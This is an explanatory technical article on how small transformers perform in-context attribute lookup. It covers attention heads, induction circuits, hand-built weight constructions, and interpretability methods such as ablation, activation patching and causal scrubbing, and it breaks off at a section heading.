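# Attribute lookup and token copying in small transformers

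## The lookup task and the parts of a transformer that can solve it

Attribute lookup is the task of finding a labelled piece of information in a text and repeating it. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, face it whenever the answer to a request already stands in the prompt: an address in a form, a variable in a program, a column name in the description of a database. To see how the network manages it, researchers strip the task down to almost nothing. Take this prompt:

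> name Mara ; city Oslo ; job baker ; query city

The right next word is "Oslo". "Name", "city" and "job" are attributes, like columns or fields in a database table, and "Mara", "Oslo" and "baker" are their values. The person they describe is the entity. The last two words of the prompt are the query, which picks out one attribute.

To answer a query, the network has to register which attribute the query names, find the matching place in the prompt, and copy the value there to the output. Experimenters can measure these three steps separately. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* (2026) used prompts such as "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo", with the answer "cedar", and tracked one internal variable for each step: the key in the query, the matching slot and the selected value.

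Lookup differs from recalling a fact learned in training. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" gets the answer from its weights, the numbers set by training, since "Rome" occurs nowhere in the prompt. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) is one recent study of how that kind of recall works. The weights can't supply Mara's location, because the next prompt may put her in Lima, so the model has to learn a procedure for finding it in the prompt. *Retrieval Motif Emergence* illustrates the difference with a control experiment. A similar model, trained to continue one fixed story of 1,168 tokens, memorised the story and reached 100% accuracy on its training passages, but ended below 3% on test passages it had not seen.

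In full-size language models the two sources can compete, for instance when a prompt contradicts a well-known fact. Early work suggested that some components promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the memorised one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later findings that these components can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Arbitrary pairings like Mara and Oslo avoid the problem because the model has no memorised answer for them.

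### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and semicolon in the prompt above is one token, the prompt has eleven tokens, with "city" at positions 4 and 11 and "Oslo" at position 5. Real tokenisers, though, often split a name into several tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers.

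That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

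where $h_0$ holds the embeddings. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, so only attention can move information from one position to another. This is why many toy models of lookup have no MLPs at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, draw the line in much the same place, with attention mainly routing information between tokens and MLPs often retrieving stored facts.

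An unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at position 11 initially encodes only the word "city" and perhaps its position. Without attention layers, the model could only predict what usually follows "city" in its training data. Attention has to bring in information about "Oslo" from six positions earlier.

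### How an attention head works

Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the stream vector $x_i$. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. (The vocabulary is unfortunate: a value vector exists at every token, whether or not that token is the value of an attribute.) Then come scores, a softmax and a weighted sum:

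$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head at position 11 gives "Oslo" a score of 5 and the other ten tokens a score of 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, "Oslo" gets 148/158 of the weight, or 94%. With a hundred other tokens instead of ten, the same score gives it only 60%.

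Apart from the rule that a head cannot look ahead, nothing in these formulas depends on word order, so models use positional encodings to supply that information. Some add a position vector to each embedding. Many current ones use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, write the resulting score as $\langle U^{j} K x_j,\, U^{i} Q x_i \rangle$, where $U$ is the rotation and $K$ and $Q$ are the key and query matrices. The two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance $i-j$. The rotation acts on many two-dimensional planes, each at a different speed. Fast planes separate neighbouring positions sharply, while slow ones are barely sensitive to distance. In theory, a model can also recover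 order without any positional encoding, since each position has access only to what came before it.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect where a head attends, and only $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect what it writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, each circuit multiplies out to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the OV table lists how much attending to a token raises or lowers every possible next token. The tables are readable in principle, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, each has 2.5 billion entries.

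In the lookup task, the QK circuit finds the token to attend to, and the OV circuit copies it. A copying OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, such as "Oslo" or "baker". Heads with such circuits are common. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads because their OV tables had mostly positive eigenvalues. They consider this strong evidence that a head copies on average, but not proof that it copies every token.

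Because of this split, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The split also allows a shortcut in the Mara prompt. A QK table that links the word "city" to the names of cities would produce "Oslo" without using the label at position 4, but would fail on "birthplace Lima ; city Oslo", where both values are city names. Arbitrary pairings of labels and values, like those in *Retrieval Motif Emergence*, rule out this shortcut.

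First-layer heads read only embeddings and positions, but second-layer heads also read what the first layer wrote, which changes what the tables can express. Two heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output. The later head uses that output to build its queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition, and its value vectors in V-composition. V-composition chains two movements of information into a longer one, so the pair behaves like a single extra head. Q- and K-composition are more relevant to lookup because they change where the later head attends. For example, the key at position 5 can initially encode only "Oslo" and its position, but once an earlier head has written there, it can also encode information about the surrounding words. Induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as completing patterns seen earlier in the text, rely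 on this kind of composition.

### Testing which parts matter

Here, a circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for some behaviour. Attention patterns alone are seldom enough to identify a circuit, so researchers also intervene on the model.

In ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, then records how the model's predictions change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If "Oslo" is no longer the top prediction after the experimenter ablates a head, the head contributes to the answer, but ablation does not show how. The head might carry the request, do the matching, or only signal that a word is due at this point. A small effect is also weak evidence, because backup heads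 can take over from a missing one. In one set of measurements that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Activation patching is more selective. The simple version in *PatchLens* (2026) uses two prompts and three runs. The first run uses the Mara prompt with "query job" and saves the internal vectors. The second uses the same prompt with "query city" instead. The third repeats the second, but with one vector replaced by its saved counterpart from the first. If the answer moves from "Oslo" towards "baker", that vector carries the request. Both prompts contain the same values in the same places, so this pair cannot show where "Oslo" itself travels. Tracing "Oslo" requires two prompts with the same query, one containing "Oslo" and the other "Lima" in its place.

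If restoring a component in a corrupted run changes nothing, the component may still be part of the mechanism, so *PatchLens* is too quick to conclude that the information sits elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda give the counterexample of an output that needs components A and B together. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, but corrupting A alone in a good run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone does nothing. Restoring therefore tests whether a component is sufficient and corrupting tests whether it is necessary, in both cases only for the prompts in the experiment.

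Another concern is that patching may put the network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens often, across many methods. It is harder to tell whether this does harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models and showed that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses. They found almost no sign of this in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, on a grammar task, the share was about 30% for an automated search that they had deliberately barred from using the genuine signal. These results are fairly reassuring about plain patching between two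 similar prompts, although the check can miss unnatural combinations of units that are each within their normal range.

All of this is easiest to study in small models. The smallest have a single layer, such as the attention-only model with two heads that Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained to pick the right name in a sentence. The models in *Retrieval Motif Emergence* have two layers, two heads per layer and vectors of 48 to 64 numbers, for a total of fewer than 100,000 parameters. The largest models that count as small here have a few tens of millions of parameters and are trained on ordinary text or code. GPT-2 small, with 124 million, is too large to count. Elhage and colleagues found some of the circuits from their toy models in large models too, but they also point out that MLPs, which their toy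 models lack, hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Matching the label or counting the places

A model can get from "query city" to "Oslo" in two ways. In content lookup, it matches the label in the query against the labels in the prompt. In positional retrieval, it finds the value by its position, such as the second pair or six tokens back. If every training prompt lists name, city and job in that order, both methods can score perfectly, so accuracy on such prompts cannot distinguish them, but reordering the pairs can. In "city Oslo ; name Mara ; job baker ; query city", content lookup still yields "Oslo", while positional retrieval yields "Mara", which is now both the second value and the token six places back.

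The boundary between lookup by content and lookup by position is slightly blurred, because "Oslo" comes one position after its label and even content lookup has to account for that offset. The distinction depends on whether the model uses the label or the position to choose between "Mara", "Oslo" and "baker".

Urrutia and colleagues (2025) defined this distinction for single heads. A head acts positionally on an input if the score at each position stays the same when the earlier tokens trade places. It acts symbolically, their term for acting by content, if each score moves with its token. They proved that a head can do both only if it spreads its attention evenly. The variance of its scores is at most the mean squared change in score when the contents vary under fixed positions plus the mean squared change when the positions vary under fixed contents. If both are near zero, the scores are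 all nearly equal. So a head that singles out "Oslo" must be sensitive to content or position, and may well be sensitive to both. A query for the latest of several "city" entries would require both.

Whether a head works by position or by content matters once prompts grow. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles with the same structure. One requires jumping back a stated number of places, the other following matching letters. When they padded the inputs with irrelevant tokens, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, which is 53 times the training length, while the number model barely generalised to longer inputs. Their analysis of idealised heads supports this result. For a head that works by position, the gap between the best and second-best score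 is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ at input length $n$, so the right token soon hardly stands out. The gap need not shrink for a head that matches content without any rotation.

GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar pattern when they answered one-step versions of the puzzles without written reasoning. At length 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results compare two tasks, so they don't show which method a model uses on a record like Mara's, where either method would work.

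## A two-layer circuit that finds an attribute by its name

Two attention heads are enough to answer "query city" by matching labels, provided they are in different layers. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies each token into the position after it, so that the position of "Oslo" also holds "city". In layer 2, an induction head compares the final "city" with these copies, attends to the position where the copy matches, and copies "Oslo" to the output. The weights are simple enough to write by hand.

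### The weights for the Mara prompt

The prompt "name Mara ; city Oslo ; job baker ; query city" contains eleven tokens but only eight different ones. The simplest embedding is one-hot: each of the eight gets a vector of eight numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The eleven positions get one-hot vectors of length eleven. Now divide the residual stream at each position into four slots:

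$$x = (\text{token},\ \text{position},\ \text{previous token},\ \text{output}).$$

That makes 8 + 11 + 8 + 8 = 35 numbers. The embedding fills the token and position slots and leaves the other two at zero.

Let $T$, $P$, $R$ and $O$ be the matrices that read the four slots, in that order. Each is an identity matrix padded with zeros, such as $T = (I\ 0\ 0\ 0)$, and its transpose writes into the same slot. Let $D$ be the matrix that turns the vector for position $i$ into the vector for position $i-1$, and the vector for position 1 into zero. The weights are then:

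| | Layer 1: previous-token head | Layer 2: induction head |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | $\beta D P$ | $\beta T$ |
| $W_K$ | $P$ | $R$ |
| $W_V$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| $W_O$ | $R^\top$ | $O^\top$ |

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the heads focus and absorbs the factor $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$ from the attention formula. The unembedding matrix is $O$, so the logits are the contents of the output slot.

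At position 5, the layer 1 query is $\beta$ times the vector for position 4. Its score is $\beta$ for position 4 and 0 for the other four positions available to it. With $\beta = 10$, $e^{\beta}$ is about 22,026, so position 4 gets 22,026/22,030 of the attention weight, or 99.98%. The head reads "city" there and writes it into the previous-token slot at position 5. It copies previous tokens in the same way throughout the prompt.

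In layer 2, the query at position 11 is $\beta$ times the vector for "city", and the keys are the previous-token slots. Ignoring the tiny blur from layer 1, the scores are:

| Position | Token | Previous-token slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | name | name | 0 |
| 2 | Mara | name | 0 |
| 3 | ; | Mara | 0 |
| 4 | city | ; | 0 |
| 5 | Oslo | city | $\beta$ |
| 6 | ; | Oslo | 0 |
| 7 | job | ; | 0 |
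| 8 | baker | job | 0 |
| 9 | ; | baker | 0 |
| 10 | query | ; | 0 |
| 11 | city | query | 0 |

With $\beta = 10$, "Oslo" gets more than 99.9% of the attention, and the head copies it into the output slot. The blur matters more when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 5$, layer 1 puts only 97% of its weight on "city" when it marks position 5, and layer 2 puts 93% on "Oslo".

The first row of the table contains a small bug. Position 1 has no predecessor, so the layer 1 head can attend only to position 1 itself and marks "name" with "name". Attention from the request "query name" would therefore split between "name" and "Mara". A dummy token at the start of the prompt fixes this.

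The circuit performs content lookup. If the pairs swap places, the mark "city" moves with "Oslo". No weight links "city" to "Oslo", so the circuit works just as well for "Lima". It depends on position only in layer 1, which requires each value to come directly after its label.

The circuit relies on K-composition, because the induction head's keys consist entirely of what the previous-token head wrote. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* explains why a single ordinary layer isn't enough. Whether to attend to "Oslo" depends on the token before it, but a first-layer head computes the attention score between two tokens from those two tokens alone. A later section covers the formal proof. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough, describes both this circuit and a variant that uses Q-composition and passes positions, rather than labels, between heads.

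### Fitting the words into fewer dimensions

With a vocabulary of 50,000, one-hot vectors for the three word slots would take up 150,000 numbers at every position. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give a version of the circuit that instead uses random $d$-dimensional vectors, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The dot product of such a vector with itself is close to 1, and its dot product with another typically has a magnitude around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.09 for $d = 128$. Because the vectors only need to be nearly orthogonal, many more than $d$ of them can share the space.

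To link an input vector $u$ to an output vector $v$, take the outer product $v u^\top$, which is a matrix. Multiplying it by $u$ gives $v(u^\top u)$, or roughly $v$, and multiplying it by any of the other vectors gives nearly zero. A weighted sum of outer products stores many such links at once:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top, \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}.$$

Bietti and colleagues call this an associative memory. It also needs no separate slots. Multiplying the vector for "city" by a fixed random matrix gives a new vector, nearly orthogonal to the original, which can serve as the mark "comes after city". The two vectors can be added together in the same 128 numbers, and later layers can still separate them.

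Write $w_E(k)$ for the input embedding of token $k$, $w_U(k)$ for its output embedding and $p_t$ for the vector of position $t$. Superscripts give the layer. Bietti and colleagues set the query matrices to the identity, so that $W_K$ alone determines the scores, and build the circuit from three sums:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\bigl(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\bigr)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k} w_U(k)\,\bigl(W_V^2 w_E(k)\bigr)^\top.$$

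Here $T$ is the length of the text. $W_K^1$ links each position to the one before it. $W_K^2$ links each label in the set $Q$ to its own mark, and $W_O^2$ turns what the induction head picks up into the matching output word. In the Mara prompt, the "city" term of $W_K^2$ gives a score of about 1 between the final "city" and its mark at position 5. All the other terms add a little noise because the space is smaller. Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough to keep this noise harmless, but do not work out how large that is. Multiplying $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ by a constant makes the attention sharper, much as $\beta$ does.

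### Does training arrive at the same matrices?

Bietti and colleagues trained models on strings of characters. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in a small Shakespeare text, which has 65 distinct characters. But a few "trigger" characters were always followed by the same partner within a string. One string might pair "a" with "b" and "t" with "s", while the next would pair its triggers with new partners. A trigger is like a label, its partner is like a value, and each return of the trigger acts as a query. The partner is unpredictable the first time a trigger appears, so the researchers measured accuracy from the second occurrence on.

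A fairly ordinary two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and MLPs, reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string and 95% when they changed from string to string. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The induction head responded only to the triggers when they were fixed, but to every repeated character when they changed. A lookup model trained on a fixed list of attributes could likewise learn a circuit that does not respond to new attribute names.

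To compare the model more closely with the three sums, the researchers simplified it. They froze the input, output and position embeddings, along with $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$, at random values. They fixed both query matrices to the identity. They trained only $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$, $W_O^2$ and a linear feed-forward layer, which can store the ordinary character frequencies. The strings were 256 characters long and the vectors had 128 dimensions, too few to give each of the 65 characters and 256 positions its own dimension.

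The trained matrices closely matched the construction. For each link, the researchers checked whether the trained matrix gave the intended output a higher score than every alternative, and the correct links dominated in all three matrices. Links in $W_K^1$ were weaker for late positions, probably because a trigger usually first appears early and one marked example is enough. Links in $W_K^2$ were weaker for rare triggers such as capital letters. Links in $W_O^2$ were about equally strong.

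A test that checks only which score is highest can miss other things a matrix has learned. These matrices do seem to have learned more, since $W_O^2$ and the feed-forward layer moved slightly away from the construction late in training. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output to select either a copied character or a merely common one.

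A model with trainable embeddings, a nonlinear MLP and layer normalisation (a rescaling step) scored similarly, which suggests that freezing so much of the network did not force the result. With four heads per layer, a single head in layer 1 did most of the marking of previous tokens, while several heads in layer 2 shared the induction step. Ablating only one of those layer 2 heads would probably understate how much the model depends on the circuit.

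Training data also mattered. Models trained on random partners for each trigger handled both random and typical partners well, while those trained only on partners typical of ordinary text did worse on unusual ones. In the Mara prompt, for example, a model trained only on plausible cities might get "city baker" wrong.

### One head per layer is enough

The construction uses a single head in each layer and no MLP. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that this is sufficient in general and bound the error. They describe the ideal induction head as a function of the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$:

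$$\mathrm{IH}_2(X_L) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} a_s\, x_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(x_L^\top W^\star x_{s-1})}{\sum_{r=2}^{L-1}\exp(x_L^\top W^\star x_{r-1})}.$$

The matrix $W^\star$ measures how well the current token $x_L$ matches the token before each candidate. For exact matching with one-hot vectors, $W^\star$ is $\beta$ times the identity. By the theorem, some two-layer, single-head transformer without feed-forward layers approximates this function to within $C/e^{p}$ in every output coordinate, for inputs of every length. The network needs only $2d$ dimensions for tokens of dimension $d$, half for the token and half for the one before it.

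The number $p$ sets how strongly the first layer focuses on the previous token. Wang and colleagues use ALiBi, a positional scheme that lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Their first head ignores content and scores a token $z$ places back at $-p(z-1)$, so the previous token scores 0 and the one before it scores $-p$. The attention weights therefore shrink by a factor of $e^{-p}$ with each step back, and at most $e^{-p}$ of the attention goes to tokens other than the previous one, however long the text is. This stray attention affects the second head's matching scores, which gives a total error of at most $2\lVert W^\star\rVert_{1,1}\,e^{-p}$, where $\lVert W^\star\rVert_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $W^\star$. For the eight-word vocabulary with $\beta = 10$, that sum is 80, so the error is below 0.008 when $p = 10$.

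The theorem bounds the error at every length, but only relative to the ideal function, which itself gives the correct token less weight as the text grows. With a matching score of 10 and 10,000 unrelated tokens, "Oslo" gets only 69% of the weight, and none of that loss counts as error. $\beta$ has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the length to keep the weight concentrated on the correct token. The proof also covers only positional schemes that add a term to the scores, and Wang and colleagues expect that extending it to rotary encoding may be difficult.

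### Induction heads in models trained on text

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in trained models before it was built deliberately. They were analyzing small attention-only models that had learned to predict ordinary text. Their one-layer models combined a table of common word pairs with "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C. Much of this was crude copying, in which a head attended to any earlier token that might plausibly come next and made it more likely. Such a head has no information about how the text used that token before.

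In a two-layer model, several second-layer heads had this access because they took their keys largely from one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. If the current token had occurred before, they attended to whatever had followed it. Otherwise they attended to a special start token and contributed almost nothing. To rule out ordinary word statistics as the explanation, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with this behaviour, since these heads' QK circuits favoured matching tokens and their OV circuits favoured copying.

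Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software they used to map which heads compose. The corrected map still included the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the circuit was slightly more complex than the minimal version even in the model that gave it its name.

The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defines induction heads by their behaviour, because reading the weights becomes too hard in models with MLPs. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current or recent tokens, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head can meet this definition without using the two-step mechanism above.

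The paper's larger hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which it measures as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The evidence covers 34 models and is weaker for larger ones. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement. In small models with MLPs, ablation clearly showed that the heads contribute, but only suggested that they account for most of in-context learning. The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. They showed that induction heads appear in these models during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves, but other kinds of composed heads might form then too.

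One experiment went beyond correlation by changing the architecture. The researchers let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, "Oslo" carries a trace of "city" from the start, and the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, now acquired it, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier in training. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token was the missing ingredient. It says less about large models, which have many other mechanisms available.

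*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also gives examples of heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-sequence test and match by meaning. One helps translate between English, French and German. When the model was given lines that each paired a phrase such as "April fish" with a number for its type, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. A head like that might find "city" when the query contains "town". But these examples are hand-picked, and the in-context learning score covers every kind of text, so neither measures how much induction heads contribute to looking up a labelled value.

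### A stricter test of the simple description

In a note added in 2023, Elhage and colleagues point to causal scrubbing as a more rigorous way to check how induction heads work. The experimenter replaces every internal value that should be irrelevant under a proposed explanation with values from the model's run on an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

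The method's developers tested it on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. They used passages ending in tokens after which repeating an earlier pattern tends to help predict the next token. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160. Feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. On their scale, an explanation scores 0% if it does no better than the unrelated text and 100% if it restores the original loss, though scores can fall outside this range.

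The textbook circuit scored 35%. Each of its three parts did better when tested alone:

| Claim about the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| They copy only the attended token's own embedding | 90% |
| Their keys come only from the previous-token head's copy of the preceding token | 79% |
| Their queries come only from the current token's embedding | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

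The weakest part was the query. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token and add a transformed version of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads read this version too, and they compare more than one token at a time. An explanation that included these extra copies and let keys and queries draw on the last three tokens recovered 86%. The previous-token head often attended to tokens further back after quotation marks and after "a" or "an", and allowing for a few such exceptions raised the figure to 89%.

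These results are consistent with the circuit being present, since the refined explanation still has keys carrying information about earlier tokens, a match and a copy. But on natural text, a trained induction head is much less tidy than the hand-built one, and the simple description leaves out some behavior that is useful for lookup, such as matching several tokens.

### Repeated labels and separators

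Suppose the record contains two cities, as in "name Mara ; city Oslo ; city Lima ; query city". Both "Oslo" and "Lima" follow "city", so both score $\beta$ and each gets half of the attention. Wang and colleagues' formula also treats all occurrences of a label alike. Trained models show a related weakness when a token has a new continuation, because they expect the old one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". The model was worse at predicting "Potter" after induction heads had formed than before.

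Matching a longer prefix helps if the surrounding words differ. For example, in the prompt "Mara city Oslo ; Ivo city Lima ; query Ivo city", a second head in layer 1 can attend two places back and copy that token into a separate slot. The induction head can then compare the last two tokens of the prompt, "Ivo city", with the two tokens before each candidate. "Oslo" scores $\beta$ because one token of "Mara city" matches, and "Lima" scores $2\beta$ because both tokens of "Ivo city" match. With $\beta = 10$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of "Lima". The longer prefix doesn't help in the record that lists two cities for Mara, because "; city" comes before both. Choosing the later city would require information about position.

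Wang and colleagues prove a general version for prefixes of $n-1$ tokens. Two layers are still enough, but the first now needs several heads. With $H$ heads, the error is at most $(C_{n,q}/H)^q$ for any positive whole number $q$, where $C_{n,q}$ grows in proportion to $nq^2$. To keep this bound small, the number of heads has to grow at least in proportion to the prefix length. This is partly because under ALiBi, a head that ignores content always attends most to the previous token. To isolate the token two or three places back, the network has to add and subtract the outputs of heads with different slopes. In an experiment with three-token prefixes, a model with eight heads and eight dimensions learned the task, and one with two heads and two dimensions failed. Because both numbers changed together, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer heads from that of having fewer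 dimensions.

Separators cause a different failure. In "name : Mara ; city : Oslo ; job : baker ; query city", the token after the first "city" is a colon, so the basic circuit outputs a colon. That is a reasonable continuation, but at the next step the circuit matches only the colon, which comes before "Mara", "Oslo" and "baker", so each gets a third of the attention. Two-token matching favors "Oslo", because the prompt now ends in "city :" and only "Oslo" follows that pair. It scores $2\beta$, while the other two values score $\beta$.

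If the model must output "Oslo" right after "query city", without producing the colon first, the first layer can attend two places back instead of one. It then marks "Oslo" with "city" directly, and the rest of the circuit stays the same. This works only if exactly one token separates each label from its value. In the original prompt without colons, the same head would mark the semicolon after "Oslo", and the circuit would output a semicolon.

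## Circuits that use position or match two labels at once

The circuit in the last section copies each label onto the value that follows it and then searches for the copy. Other circuits can also get from "query city" to "Oslo". If every record has the same layout, one head can attend directly to the value's position. In any layout, a pair of heads can find the label first and then move one position to the right. When several people share the same attributes, the circuit has to match both the person and the attribute.

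### A fixed slot for each attribute

Suppose every prompt follows the layout "name … ; city … ; job … ; query …", with a single token in each gap. The values then always stand at positions 2, 5 and 8, so the model needs only a small table that turns "name" into 2, "city" into 5 and "job" into 8. A head can store this table in its query matrix. With the one-hot slots from the last section, where $T$, $P$ and $O$ read the token, position and output slots, the weights are

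$$W_Q = \beta\,\bigl(p_2 t_{\text{name}}^\top + p_5 t_{\text{city}}^\top + p_8 t_{\text{job}}^\top\bigr)\,T, \qquad W_K = P, \qquad W_V = T, \qquad W_O = O^\top.$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$ and $t_w$ the vector for the word $w$. The final "city" produces the query $\beta p_5$, which scores $\beta$ at position 5 and 0 at the other ten. With $\beta = 10$, "Oslo" gets 99.95% of the attention. Replacing the label at position 4 with any other word would not change the answer.

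One layer is enough because the score depends only on the final word and the candidate's position, which are both available before any attention.

The table can also store distances, with "city" meaning six places back. That version suits rotary encoding. Give every token the same key vector $u$, and let the query for "city" be $\beta u$ turned by six steps. The score at position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \beta \sum_k \lVert u_k\rVert^2 \cos\bigl(\theta_k\,(i-j-6)\bigr),$$

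where $u_k$ is the part of $u$ in the $k$-th rotation plane and $\theta_k$ is that plane's speed. Every cosine reaches its maximum at a distance of six.

A table of positions fails when anything before the value changes length, and a table of distances fails when anything after the value changes length. For example, in "name Mara Lind ; city Oslo", the two-token name puts "city" at position 5, so the version that uses positions outputs "city" instead of "Oslo". Neither version can handle an attribute missing from its table, whereas the label-matching circuit can work with any label in its vocabulary.

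### Finding the label, then stepping to its value

The second construction keeps the flexibility of label matching but passes a position between the heads. It replaces the previous-token slot with a pointer slot of eleven numbers, enough to hold one position vector. The matrix $S$ reads this slot. As before, $D$ moves a position vector one place back, so its transpose $D^\top$ moves it one place forward. In the table below, $[A; B]$ means matrix $A$ stacked on top of matrix $B$.

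| | Layer 1: find the label | Layer 2: read the next token |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | $\beta\,[T; -P]$ | $\beta D^\top S$ |
| $W_K$ | $[T; P]$ | $P$ |
| $W_V$ | $P$ | $T$ |
| $W_O$ | $S^\top$ | $O^\top$ |

In layer 1, the final "city" matches the earlier "city" at position 4. It also matches itself, which the $-P$ term is meant to cancel. The head copies the vector for position 4 into the pointer slot at position 11. In layer 2, the query matrix turns 4 into 5, and the head attends to position 5 and copies "Oslo" to the output.

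This is Q-composition, because the second head builds its query from the first head's output. The circuit still performs content lookup, since the label decides which value it returns. But the first head passes a position to the second, so an experimenter who found a position vector at the end of the prompt could easily mistake the circuit for positional retrieval.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* briefly reports evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2 but gives no measurements. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their positional embedding, and the induction head rotates that embedding one token forward. This works when position vectors consist of pairs such as $(\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$, because rotating by the angle $\omega$ moves every position $t$ to $t+1$. According to *Induction heads—illustrated*, position vectors often have this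 form, either by design or because training gives them a similar structure. The walkthrough adds that these heads seem to form less easily than K-composition heads, because the network has to move positions between tokens and do arithmetic on them.

Repeated labels also affect the pointer circuit more than the label-matching circuit. If "city" occurs $m$ times, the first head divides its attention among the copies, and the pointer slot holds the average of $m$ position vectors. Each candidate value then scores only $\beta/m$ in layer 2. In "city A ; city B ; city C ; city D ; query city" with $\beta = 10$, the four values together get 83% of the attention, and the rest goes to labels and semicolons. The label-matching circuit also divides its attention four ways, but almost all of it goes to the values. With a term in layer 1 that favours later positions, the pointer circuit could select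 the latest "city" and avoid the averaging.

### What the positional encoding allows

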